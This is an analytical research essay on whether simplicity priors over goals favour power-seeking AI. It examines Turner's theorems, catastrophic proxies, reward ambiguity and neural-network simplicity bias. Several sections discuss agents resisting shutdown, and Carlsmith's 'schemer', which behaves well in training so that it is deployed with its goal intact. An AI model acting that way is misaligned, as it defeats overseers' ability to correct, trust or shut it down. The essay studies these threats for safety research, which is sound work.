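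The objection is weaker if the prior is supposed to describe a particular process. A designer's programming language and code library already have short names for some things and long names for others, whether or not those names are natural. Cross suggests choosing a universal machine whose simplicity prior matches the inductive bias of a real learning algorithm, which is its tendency to find some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

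Cross's is the only one of these proposals that could give a probability for an actual AI system. It could also settle how much weight to give ties, which symmetry can't do. But the answer would hold only for the algorithm whose bias was measured, and measuring that bias would be the hard part. Anyone who had measured it well enough to choose the right machine could probably estimate the share of power-seeking goals from the same measurements, without a universal machine.

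## Rewards over states, features and histories

Before choosing a universal machine, you have to decide what a goal can depend on. Turner and colleagues let it depend only on states, so a state has the same reward however the agent got there. A goal could also depend on the whole history of the agent's actions and observations, or on only a few measurable features of each state. This choice affects which swaps turn NPS goals into PS goals and which goals have short programs.

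### Scoring the whole history

Suppose the agent in the two-room world acts for ten steps and has two buttons. At the first step, button 0 shuts it down and button 1 takes it to the hallway. At every later step, button 0 takes it to room A and button 1 takes it to room B. In *off*, the buttons do nothing, but in the model the agent still presses one at each step.

There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of button presses, and half of them start with shutdown. If the goal can give each sequence its own score, shutting down leaves the agent 512 sequences to choose from, and so does carrying on. If the goal can depend only on the states the agent visits, all 512 sequences that start with shutdown count as the same history, so there is one history with shutdown and 512 without. If the goal can depend only on the final state, there are three outcomes.

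| What the goal can depend on | Scores to fill in | Chance that carrying on is best, if all scores differ | PS to NPS odds, if each score is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every button press | 1,024 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
| Every state visited | 513 | 512/513 | about 10^154 to 1 |
| The final state | 3 | 2/3 | 3 to 1 |

The last two columns assume a uniform prior, under which every way of filling in the scores is equally likely. In the top row, changing the first button press in every sequence turns each PS goal into an NPS goal and vice versa, so the two classes are the same size. With scores of 0 and 1, almost every table has a 1 in each half and is therefore a tie, so PS and NPS goals each have a probability of only about 7 × 10^(−155).

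Turner compared these three cases in 2021, using an agent that flips the pixels of an image. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour will tend to look like random twitching when a goal can score each sequence of actions separately. When a goal scores the sequence of images, the tendency to stay alive is very strong. In a 50-step example, Turner calculated that a random goal is about 10^117 times less likely to favour dying than someone picking twice at random from all the atoms in the universe is to pick the same atom both times.

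A commenter on Turner's argument described a similar effect in chess. Someone had a chess program evaluate positions by assigning them random numbers, then played it against itself at different search depths. The deeper searches consistently won. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest random number, so the program tended to choose moves that kept more moves available later, which is useful in real chess.

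Assigning a random reward to every position is about as far from a simplicity prior as possible. The chess result and the table both show what happens when goals have no pattern.

### Adding a log to the world

The commenter ofer used histories to criticize the theorems. Any MDP can be changed so that its state includes a log of all the agent's past actions. The log doesn't affect anything else, but two different sequences of actions can no longer lead to the same state. The state graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and if rewards are independent draws from one distribution, every state has the same POWER. ofer found it absurd that a harmless log could stop the case for power-seeking from applying.

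Turner accepted the mathematics but argued that the log isn't harmless, because it records the agent's choices even after the agent has been blown up, which a security camera in the room wouldn't do. Turner also pointed out that any goal from the original world ignores the log, so such a goal is very unusual in the new world.

ofer replied that a world can contain such a log without anyone adding it. If the world is deterministic and its past can be worked out from its present, the full state already reveals what the agent did, except where two actions have the same effect. Turner's own notes agree, provided that the agent sees the full state. A model that tracks every atom could easily be like this, so the log isn't just a trick.

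The log matters much less under a simplicity prior than under a uniform one. A program for a goal in the original world needs only a fixed extra instruction to ignore the log, so adding the log reduces the goal's weight by at most a constant factor. Under a uniform prior, goals that ignore the log have almost no probability. In the ten-step world, only 8 of the 2^1,024 yes-or-no tables depend on the final state alone.

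### Whether simple goals bring the tendency back

Turner suggested that a simplicity prior might restore the tendency to keep options open, arguing that the goals we might give an agent are structured and aren't random preferences over action sequences. On the related subject of code length, ofer argued that a reward function that considers n actions generally takes 2^n bits to write down.

For ten button presses, a typical table takes 1,024 bits, one for each sequence, and very few tables have a much shorter program. A rule that depends only on the final state needs 3 bits to specify which of the three states score 1. It also needs code to work out the final state, which in this world means checking the first button press and, if the agent carried on, the last one. If that code takes 60 bits (an invented figure), the rule takes 63 bits and is 2^961 times as probable as a typical table.

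However, there are 2^1,024 tables. One short program can print any of them by copying out the next 1,024 bits, so the tables' combined weight depends only on the length of the program's fixed part. If the fixed part takes 30 bits, the tables have a total weight of 2^(−30), while the eight final-state rules have a total weight of 2^(−60). As long as scores are 0 or 1, this hardly affects the odds between PS and NPS goals, because nearly all the tables are ties.

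The effect is large with whole-number scores from 0 to 255. About 12% of random tables are then PS and another 12% are NPS. If the fixed part still takes about 30 bits, these tables have so much more weight than the final-state rules that the overall odds are almost exactly even. Patternless goals can therefore cancel the tendency under a simplicity prior too, even though each one is extremely improbable.

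Turner also noticed a problem with the short rules, because programs Turner called "reasonably simple" can make any sequence of actions optimal. These programs give a score of 1 if the agent takes a particular action at a particular time after a particular history, and 0 otherwise. Turner therefore thought that a simplicity prior over action histories would change the numbers but not the conclusion that the tendency disappears. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that simplicity might bring it back.

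The ten-step world has 2,046 rules of this kind, one for each way a sequence can begin. Half of them (1,023) begin with shutdown and half with carrying on. If every button press takes one bit, the two groups have the same code lengths, so these rules favour neither shutdown nor carrying on.

The overall odds then depend on how much weight each family of short rules has. Suppose these are the only goals, and all eight final-state rules are equally probable. If the two families have the same total weight, the odds of PS to NPS are 7 to 5. If the final-state rules have 1,000 times as much total weight as the action rules, the odds are close to 3 to 1, and in the reverse case they are nearly even.

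Settling this would require adding up the weights of all the goals that aren't ties and showing that most of the weight belongs to goals about outcomes. The result depends on what information the program receives. If it receives only the button presses, a rule about outcomes has to include enough of the world's dynamics to work out where the agent ends up. This is the same objection ofer made to Turner's constant. If the program also receives the list of states, checking the last state is about as easy as checking the first action.

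Turner's best evidence is a challenge he gave ofer, which was to write a reward function over the states of Pac-Man that makes the best player start by circling the level counterclockwise, when later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Such functions exist, but they seem hard to specify. The task is trivial if the reward function can use a log of the player's actions. The challenge shows that arbitrary behaviour is hard to describe using goals about states, but it doesn't show that a simplicity prior would favour such goals.

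There is also a limit on how much simplicity can help, which neither Turner nor ofer mentions. Changing the first button press in every sequence just swaps the two halves of the table. If an instruction to do this takes c bits, then

2^(−c) × P(NPS) ≤ P(PS) ≤ 2^c × P(NPS).

The lower bound is Turner's. The upper bound is new because this swap turns every PS goal into an NPS goal, whereas swapping *off* with room A leaves some PS goals as they are. It stays the same however many rooms you add, so more options can't make the tendency arbitrarily strong.

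### Rewards built from a few features

Designers rarely write a separate score for every state or history. They reward things they can measure, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man or touchdowns in football. Turner later acknowledged that most permutations of such goals are implausible, because they assign rewards to states without any simple rule connecting those rewards to what anyone can observe.

The simplest feature-based reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = α · f(s), where f(s) is the list of feature values in state s and α is the list of weights. The natural permutation swaps these weights instead of the rewards of individual states. The weights correspond to the settings of Turner and Tadepalli's decision rules.

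Defining rewards over features can strengthen the tendency to keep options open. In one of Turner's small worlds, going left leads to a triangle or a blank square, and going right leads to a circle, a star or a blank square. The reward depends only on the shape. If one shape has the highest weight and that weight is positive, going right is best for two thirds of the permutations of the weights. When the rewards of individual states are permuted instead, going right is guaranteed to be best for only half of the permutations.

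Features can also remove the tendency towards power-seeking. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", swapping their weights turns every goal that favours survival into one that favours death, and vice versa. This holds however many options survival leaves open.

Sometimes swapping the weights doesn't reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the features are map coordinates, going left leads to (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) or (1, 1). If both weights are −1, going left is best, and swapping them changes nothing. Turner's general condition requires every plausible goal that favours the smaller set of options to have a permuted version that is also plausible. No swap of the coordinates meets this condition here.

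Turner's lower bound has the same weakness. The swap it relies on is always possible if the prior covers every computable reward function, but it may be impossible if programs can print only feature weights.

Suppose the only feature is energy use, which is 0 in *off*, 1 in room A and 2 in room B. With a weight of −1, the rewards are 0, −1 and −2, and shutting down is best. Swapping the rewards of *off* and room A gives −1, 0 and −2. No weight on energy use can produce those rewards, so the swapped goal has zero probability under this prior. A positive weight produces a PS goal, since the agent then does best by going to room B. But if designers only penalise energy use, that goal is ruled out too, and P(PS) is zero however the prior distributes probability over the penalties.

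A more realistic prior would favour weighted sums but also allow other programs. The swapped goal would then be possible, but its program would need extra bits to switch from weights to a general-purpose language. If the switch takes 30 bits, c in Turner's bound rises by 30, and the guarantee falls by a factor of about a billion.

Penalties don't always make an agent passive, though, and whether they lead it to seek power depends on the details of the world. Turner considered a reward in the strategy game StarCraft II that depends on the resources a player has at the end. If every weight is negative, the player wants to get rid of its resources, and Turner saw no real incentive to seek power. A commenter objected that a player who started with a huge stockpile would have to build infrastructure to spend it, and might attack an opponent who could interfere. Turner agreed that this could happen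 in other games, but said that in StarCraft II building a unit or two is enough.

### Shah's argument about explicit utility functions

In 2018, Rohin Shah argued that calling an agent a utility maximiser tells you almost nothing about its behaviour, because you can always define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. With such a function, even a robot that twitches forever is a perfect utility maximiser. Shah made an exception for agents that contain an explicit utility function and choose actions to maximise it. Someone has to be able to write that function down, so it must be fairly simple, and Shah thought that simple utility functions were particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

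The first step is reasonable because nobody can store a separate score for every history of a large world. An explicit utility function therefore has to be much shorter than a typical table of such scores.

The second step is weaker, as one of Shah's own examples shows. Shah describes an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with A, and doesn't consider it goal-directed. But "1 for each action that starts with A" is a very short, explicit utility function. More generally, every simple behaviour has a simple utility function, even if the behaviour is pointless, because if a program for a deterministic policy takes k bits, a utility function that rewards following that policy takes only k bits plus a constant.

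One commenter defended the link between intelligence and goals by arguing that an arbitrary policy would need a look-up table larger than the universe. Shah replied that you can still build a robot that twitches at random. Limits on size rule out most such tables, but not short rules about actions.

A better defence is that nobody would write a utility function for an agent that always chooses the letter A, since programming the behaviour directly is easier. People write utility functions when they care about a result and don't know which actions will achieve it. I find this convincing as a claim about designers, but it replaces the simplicity prior with evidence about why people write utility functions.

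Goal-directed behaviour also isn't the same as power-seeking. "Be in *off*" is a simple, explicit goal about an outcome, and an agent that pursues it will shut itself down. Turner thought such goals were rare among goals about states and could think of only one, valuing dying above everything else. A penalty on energy use is another example, and even a few such goals can still have a large share of the probability under a simplicity prior.

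## Simplicity among goals that fit the same behaviour

For a trained agent, the simplicity prior should cover only the goals that fit, meaning those whose best policy does what the designer accepted in training. For example, a designer who wants coffee won't keep a robot that stares at the wall, even if the goal that makes it stare has a short description.

Call the set of fitting goals F. Restricting the prior to F removes every other goal and rescales the weights of the rest, so a goal R in F gets the probability

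P(R | F) = 2^(−K(R)) / Σ 2^(−K(R′)), summed over every R′ in F.

The sum is the same for every goal, so it cancels when you compare two classes:

If F is the set of goals that fit the same behaviour, and PS and NPS are the power-seeking and non-power-seeking goals, then P(PS | F) / P(NPS | F) = total weight of the PS goals in F / total weight of the NPS goals in F, where a goal's weight is its probability under the simplicity prior.

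Suppose only two goals fit, an NPS goal of 30 bits and a PS goal of 50 bits. Their weights under the bare prior are tiny, about 10^(−9) and 10^(−15). After the restriction to goals that fit, they share all the probability, and the NPS goal is 1,048,576 times as probable as the PS goal. If the lengths were swapped, the PS goal would have a probability of 99.9999%.

A 20-bit difference in description length can decide between two goals that explain the training equally well. More training of the same kind won't change the odds. They change only if the agent faces a situation in which the two goals favour different actions.

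### What training does to the lower bound

By Turner's theorem, each non-power-seeking goal has a power-seeking partner whose description is at most c bits longer. Under the restricted prior, a partner counts only if it also fits the observed behaviour.

Suppose the designer trains agents in the hallway of the two-room world with the off switch disconnected, and keeps only those that go to room B. A goal fits if it gives room B a higher reward than room A. One NPS goal that fits gives 3 to *off*, 0 to room A and 1 to room B. If you swap the rewards of *off* and room A, the new goal doesn't fit, because room A now has the higher reward. But swapping the rewards of *off* and room B gives a PS goal that fits, and this works for every NPS goal that fits. The bound therefore still holds in this case, provided that you use the swap with room B.

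Once goals have to match training data, changing the sign of every reward no longer works. It reverses the preference between the two rooms, so every goal that fitted the data stops fitting. We therefore lose the constant that didn't depend on the world.

It is safer to swap only places that the agent never reached in training. For example, if the agent never saw room C, swapping *off* with room C leaves its behaviour in training unchanged. Turner doesn't restrict the prior in this way, but the rest of the proof still holds.

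The bound fails if the training includes the decision itself. If the designer connects the switch and keeps only agents that press it, no goal that is PS for that decision fits the training behaviour, so P(PS | F) is zero however short the PS goals are.

### The argument that intended goals are complex

A commenter on Turner's theorem wanted to use it to compare PS goals with aligned goals. An agent with what the commenter called an inner-aligned goal does its best to achieve the objective it was trained on, while one with a human-aligned goal does what people actually want. Both goals are probably complicated. If the simplest goal is at least 20 bits shorter than either, and c is 15, then some PS goal should be at least 5 bits shorter than any aligned goal, and PS goals would outweigh aligned ones. The commenter knew that c isn't really 15, but thought it might still be smaller than the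 difference in length between the simplest goal and the aligned ones, at least in the messy training environments that people expect to use.

Turner liked the idea and found the conclusion plausible, but wasn't sure the sketch worked. The simplest goal is probably a constant function, which values all options equally. Other very simple functions probably produce ties too, so the theorem doesn't turn them into short power-seeking goals.

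The commenter then suggested starting from the simplest goal that isn't a tie, which fixes the arithmetic. If that goal has k bits and the intended goal has a bits, some PS goal has at most k + c bits, and its weight is at least 2^(a−k−c) times that of the intended goal. With k = 30, c = 15 and a = 50, the factor is 32. If k is still 30 but c is over 100, as ofer estimated for the search construction, the intended goal would have to be longer than 130 bits for the factor to exceed 1. A full account of human values would easily be that long, but "collect the gold coins" might not be.

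The repaired argument still uses the bare prior. A very short power-seeking goal, such as "1 for room A", is no threat if the agent has to go to room B to pass training. The argument needs a short power-seeking goal that fits the training behaviour, and Turner's theorem doesn't show that one exists.

A goal can be both aligned and power-seeking. A robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, so its goal can be what the designer intended and still be power-seeking. Showing that power-seeking goals outweigh aligned ones would therefore involve counting some goals in both groups.

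### Catastrophic goals that pass a test

Cross and colleagues avoid this overlap by sorting goals by the outcomes they lead to. In their model, researchers have a human value function f, which scores every state of the world. They train an agent until its own value function g passes a test of similarity to f, and then let it optimise the world for g. The test is a proxy condition, and any g that passes it is a proxy.

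Their model of optimisation starts with a probability for each state and shifts it towards states that g scores highly. As the agent's optimising power grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum. A proxy is catastrophic if this drives the expected value of f down to its minimum for any starting probabilities and any optimisation method.

In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People give a score of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning only one, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. An agent that gives the crash a score of 1 but otherwise agrees with people's scores disagrees with them about only one of the four settings.

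The Boltzmann optimiser, one of the methods that the model allows, multiplies the probability of each state by e^(k × g) and rescales, where k is the optimising power. If all four settings start equally likely, the probability of the crash is 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99.3% at k = 50. The expected human value falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.006.

For finite worlds in which people rate no state as perfect, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists unless the test forces g to equal f everywhere. The test can be less strict when some states are perfect. For example, if f takes at least three different values and ten states are perfect, the test can allow ten disagreements between g and f and still rule out a catastrophic proxy, because such a proxy must differ from f on all ten perfect states and also overrate a bad state.

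In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out every catastrophic proxy. Even if the researchers require that f and g almost never differ by more than a tiny amount, some catastrophic proxy still meets the requirement. It has a spike at the state that people like least, and the spike can be so narrow that the test is very unlikely to detect it.

A more demanding test requires the agent to care about everything that people care about. For example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It may still trade them off at the wrong rate and serve as many terrible meals as it can. An outcome is efficient if improving it in one respect always makes it worse in another. For any level of human value, there is such a proxy that ends up at or below that level if and only if people rate some efficient outcome that low.

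Cross and colleagues say that the proxy with the spike isn't particularly natural. In the railway example, you can count how unusual it is. If scores come in steps of 0.1 and the test allows one disagreement, 41 value functions pass, and only one of them makes the crash strictly best. Its probability is 1 in 41 only if all 41 are equally likely.

Code length gives a different comparison. In a finite world, a program can compute the table for f, find the state with the lowest score, set any perfect scores to 0, and then raise that state's score to 1. (Cross and colleagues use this construction but don't count its bits.) The added code has a fixed length, so some catastrophic proxy is at most a constant number of bits longer than f. If the code takes 40 bits, the proxy has at least 9 × 10^(−13) of the weight of f. This lower bound is the same kind of guarantee as Turner's and is about as weak.

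Proxies that are *shorter* than f are a bigger worry. Suppose people value a restaurant at 2 × satisfaction + meals. The opposite trade-off, satisfaction + 2 × meals, takes about the same number of bits, so simplicity doesn't favour either. But satisfaction + meals may be shorter than both. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses when maximising a simplified measure, such as test scores in place of education, is harmful. Cross and colleagues credit Neth with suggesting that a proxy can respond to everything people care about and still be simpler than human values.

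### When the data are complicated

A commenter on Winter Cross's account of the problem questioned the use of a simplicity prior for a learned value function, because training data are massive and the learned function may be about as complex as the information in them. The commenter thought it would be unsafe to assume the function is simpler when the concern is catastrophe.

The restricted prior allows for a complex function. If the data contain a million bits of information about the goal that nothing else explains, every goal that fits must take roughly a million bits to describe. A fitting goal of 1,000,000 bits is still 1,048,576 times as probable as one of 1,000,020 bits, because the ratio depends only on the 20-bit difference in length.

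However, a large dataset needn't contain much information about the goal. If an agent walks to the gold coin in each of a million mazes, "go to the coin" explains every episode, given the mazes. But people's ratings of essays reflect thousands of tastes and mistakes, and a goal that reproduces every rating exactly has to encode them.

The commenter is right that the goal isn't guaranteed to be short. But complexity doesn't make a goal safer, and a goal that fits a million bits of human ratings can still differ from the intended one in situations that nobody rated.

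### A reward function and its negative

So far, a goal has counted as fitting only if the agent's behaviour is the best way to pursue it. If the agent may be irrational, many more goals fit. In the model from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a planner p turns a reward function R into the agent's policy π, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases.

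For any planner p, define the opposite planner −p as the one that does with each reward function what p does with its negative. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

An agent that perfectly maximizes R behaves exactly like an agent that perfectly minimizes −R. If an agent leaves the hallway for room B, it might like room B and plan well, or it might hate room B and reliably choose whatever is worst by its own standards.

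To write down the second pair, take any program that prints p and R and add an instruction to reverse both. So

K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of that instruction. Reversing both again restores the original pair, so the inequality also holds the other way round. The two pairs differ in length by at most c bits, and a simplicity prior can't favour either one by more than a factor of 2^c.

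Turner's bound also applies a short program to a goal. Reversing the signs of the rewards alone would make a fitting goal stop fitting, but changing the planner as well keeps the behaviour the same. No amount of training data can distinguish the original planner and reward function from the changed pair. The ambiguity remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where the observer knows the policy perfectly in every state.

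They also find pairs that are absurd but very short. One combines a reward function that is 0 everywhere with a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. In another, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Running p on R gives π, so K(π) can't be much larger than K(p, R) for any pair that fits. Each absurd pair takes only a little code on top of π, so it can't be much longer than the shortest pair that fits.

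The planner-reward pair that most people would consider correct is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. A correct account of a person has to include, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers sway that person's judgement of prices, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also involves choices that the behaviour doesn't settle, since people disagree about what counts as rational. All of this assumes a language in which reversing a sign or applying a planner takes few bits.

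The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of whether an agent will resist shutdown, because every pair of planner and reward function that fits gives the same policy. It matters when the reward function is paired with a different planner. If engineers replace the agent's planner with an optimal one and keep its reward function, an agent that liked room B will keep going there, but one that hated it will now stay away. Someone who builds a second agent to serve the inferred goal faces the same problem.

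Most people would rule out the second agent because they believe nothing so competent could be trying to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a normative assumption, one that you can't infer from the observations. It is a very reasonable assumption about a trained agent, but it isn't about simplicity.

### Goals that fit because the agent is pretending

An agent that plans well can also pass training with the wrong goal. If it knows it is in training and cares about what happens afterwards, it may behave as the designers want so that they deploy it with its goal intact. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such an agent a schemer in his report on whether AI systems will do this.

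Scheming would fix the weak point in the argument that intended goals are complex. F would again include the short PS goals that training should have eliminated, because a schemer can behave as trained with almost any goal that gives it a reason to want power later. Training could then find a short goal among a vast range, while an honest agent must have one of the few goals that the trained behaviour directly serves. Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

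Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but estimates that the advantage is small. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. Leaving honesty out of the goal would then save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even this overstates the saving, since a schemer must understand honesty to fake it, so both kinds of model already have the concept. What matters is how many more parameters it takes to make one known concept the goal instead of another. This is a conditional code length like K(R|M), where M, the model's picture of the world, is given. If the model has 2^50 concepts, it can give each a 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept instead of the simplest one takes at most 50 extra parameters,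 or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Under a simplicity prior, a difference of 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. The difference could therefore be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how strongly training favours short goals. Carlsmith compares it with the model's capacity, and explicitly doesn't assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity. Under that assumption, Carlsmith's estimate allows for the possibility that schemers have an enormous advantage.

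It is only an upper limit, and added complexity elsewhere in the schemer could cancel it. A schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may need extra machinery. If that machinery takes 60 bits more than an honest model needs, the honest model is simpler overall by at least 10 bits, or a factor of 1,024 in prior probability.

Carlsmith also thinks a strong preference for simple goals leads to odd predictions. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained entirely on collecting gold coins should end up with that goal. Carlsmith doubts this, and expects a schemer's goal to have some connection with its training. But if concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals, the intended goal should be more likely too.

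### Counting goals and weighing them

Carlsmith separates Hubinger's argument from a plainer one that doesn't involve simplicity. The plainer argument is that many goals would lead a model to scheme and few would not, so a model that does well in training is probably a schemer. The number of goals that lead to scheming doesn't make any one of them shorter to describe, and Carlsmith warns against presenting that number as a kind of simplicity.

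Counting the functions that fit the training data can give very different probabilities from weighting them by simplicity. Suppose a model answers yes or no to 1,024 possible questions, and training fixes 1,000 of the answers. The other 24 are open, so 2^24 functions fit, or about 17 million. If they were all equally likely, the intended function would have almost no chance.

A single function with a short program can matter far more than the number of functions that fit. Suppose that the intended function follows a rule with a 60-bit program. You can write any of the alternatives as that program plus 24 bits for the open answers and some code to put them in place. Even if this code takes only 10 bits, the 17 million alternatives written this way have a combined weight of 1/1,024 of the intended rule's. But if a different rule has a 50-bit program, gives the same 1,000 answers and gets the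 other 24 wrong, it outweighs the intended rule by 1,024 to one.

People argued over the two views again after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025. A supporter of the book had compared training data to a shape that people draw, and the AI to another shape that has to pass a test against it. In this analogy, countless shapes would pass about equally well, so nobody should expect to get the one they had in mind.

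A critic who also feared superintelligence rejected the analogy because it treats complicated shapes as being as likely as simple ones. Neural networks appear to favour simple functions, so anyone making the argument has to show that the simplest function that fits is a bad one. The critic added that if training were so unpredictable, it would be hard to explain why customising today's language models works.

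Another supporter replied that a preference for simplicity doesn't imply a preference for what people want. The data may contain regularities that the people who produced it can't see, and the simplest function that captures all of them could look very strange. Image classifiers, which the critic had brought up, are a real example. They often rely on patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to people, and someone who knows this can alter a picture so that the classifier mislabels it but a person notices no difference.

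By then the disagreement had narrowed considerably. The critic accepted that a more careful counting argument might work, and that the danger grows as developers rely less on human text and more on rewards they might specify badly. The supporter accepted that simplicity complicated the argument but thought the conclusion still held. Both saw the main question as which function is the simplest that fits the training data, and neither could answer it for a future system.

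In August 2026, Cross and colleagues listed the probability of a catastrophic proxy as an open problem. They considered a simplicity prior because of evidence that machine-learning models favour simple functions.

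## Whether trained networks resemble draws from a simplicity prior

Much of the evidence that machine-learning models favour simple functions comes from experiments on neural networks. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and each setting of the weights gives a function from inputs to outputs. If random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, the network has something like a simplicity prior before training.

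### Drawing networks at random

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs can combine in 128 ways, so a function is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 of them, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one produced. Earlier experiments had found that the probability P(f) of getting the function f obeys a bound of the form

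P(f) ≲ 2^(−a × C(f) + b),

where a and b don't depend on f, and C(f) is a computable estimate of f's code length. Mingard and colleagues used a standard compression method and measured how far it shrinks the string of answers. A compressor misses some patterns, though. A million digits of π have a short program but look random to it.

The bound limits the probability of complicated functions but doesn't guarantee simple functions any minimum probability. Turner's proof needs such a minimum, because it relies on a power-seeking (PS) goal having some probability if its program is short. A network could satisfy the bound exactly and still almost never produce the function you get by swapping two rewards.

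To test whether the bias explains why networks do well on new data, Mingard and colleagues compared networks with a stronger and a weaker bias. In one type of network, drawing the starting weights from a wider spread weakens the bias. They trained networks of this type with a narrow spread (1) and a wide spread (8) on 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training answers, so a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test. When the right function was simple, the narrow-spread networks did clearly better than the wide-spread ones. The narrow-spread networks usually settled on functions simpler than the right one, while the wide-spread networks usually settled on more complex ones. When the right function was very complex, both did badly.

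The strength of the bias matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. The narrow-spread networks roughly followed this pattern. In the wide-spread networks, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complicated functions that a random network nearly always produced a complicated one.

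A weaker bias would have two opposite effects on a prior over goals. If halving a goal's weight takes two extra bits instead of one, swapping rewards with a 15-bit instruction lowers a goal's weight by a factor of about 181 instead of 32,768, so Turner's guarantee gets stronger. But if the number of goals doubles with each extra bit, the 60-bit goals together have about a million times the weight of the 20-bit ones, so short goals hardly matter.

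### Drawing networks until one fits

The restriction to goals that fit the training behaviour can also be imitated experimentally, by drawing random weights until a network gets every training example right. If a random network does so with probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average, which is too many for any large task. Ordinary training instead uses gradient descent, which starts from one random setting and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. If both methods produced each function equally often, training would amount to a draw from the network's own prior, restricted to functions that fit the training data.

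Mingard and colleagues think that, to a first approximation, trained networks do resemble draws from a simplicity prior. A function that gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. They multiplied these probabilities by the prior from random networks to predict how complex the learned functions would be, and the predictions captured the main trends in networks trained from 1,000 different starting points. They also cite a 2021 comparison that found close agreement for many datasets and network designs.

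*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found a larger difference. It studied dataset sizes between those of two earlier experiments that had disagreed. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random networks until they found ones that fitted up to 32 examples, and these did worse on new data than trained networks. Yang and colleagues used much more data and found that typical networks that fitted it did about as well as trained ones, or better. Pakman and colleagues used networks with about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1.

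Networks that fit 600 images are too rare to find by drawing at random, so the researchers used a method from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the possible weight settings and increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. This pushes the walk towards rare networks, and the size of the push needed gives an estimate of how rare they are. The longest runs took over 600 hours. The table gives the results for the smallest network on two sets of images, handwritten digits and clothing.

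| Training images | Digits, random network that fits | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random network that fits | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap between gradient descent and draws from the restricted prior mostly shrank as the data grew, although it widened between 300 and 600 images in a few cases. With 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 percentage points for every network on both datasets. Training therefore adds something that a draw from the restricted prior lacks. Pakman and colleagues warn that their networks differ from the usual kind, whose weights can take many values.

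Even equal accuracy wouldn't settle the question about shutdown, because two methods can each get 90% of new images right and make different mistakes. The odds between PS and non-power-seeking (NPS) goals depend on what an agent does in one particular situation, and average accuracy over 10,000 test images doesn't measure that.

### Simple for a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, networks that can use information from the surrounding words when processing each word. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) summarises earlier findings about their bias towards simplicity. In 2022, researchers found that transformers favour simple functions more strongly than LSTMs, an older type of network for text. In 2023, researchers found that on tasks where the test inputs are longer than the training inputs, transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits the data. RASP is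 a small programming language designed around what transformers can compute.

For tasks like these, RASP is a fair candidate for the language Cross wanted, one whose short programs match the bias of a real learning algorithm. But RASP can't express every program, and a short RASP program describes how to process text, not what an agent is trying to achieve.

Other results show how far a transformer's bias can depart from code length. A very short program can check whether a string has an odd number of 1s, but changing any single bit changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that transformers have trouble learning functions this sensitive to their input. A related study from the same year, described in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), found that the bias is so extreme that one can construct noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn. The number of bits that a swap adds to a goal's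 program is therefore a poor guide to how hard the swapped goal is for a transformer to learn.

The closest mathematical link between transformers and code length comes from Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. Engineers often add weight decay to training, which pushes every weight towards zero. Musat considers transformers that apply the same layer again and again, have unlimited working memory and store each weight with fixed precision. For a function f with code length K(f), the smallest total weight (in suitable units) of a network that computes f approaches

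K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows. One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights. With n of them, each takes about log₂ n bits, nearly all of which specify where the weight is. The other half turns a program into a network by storing its bits in the positions of the non-zero weights, at about the same rate.

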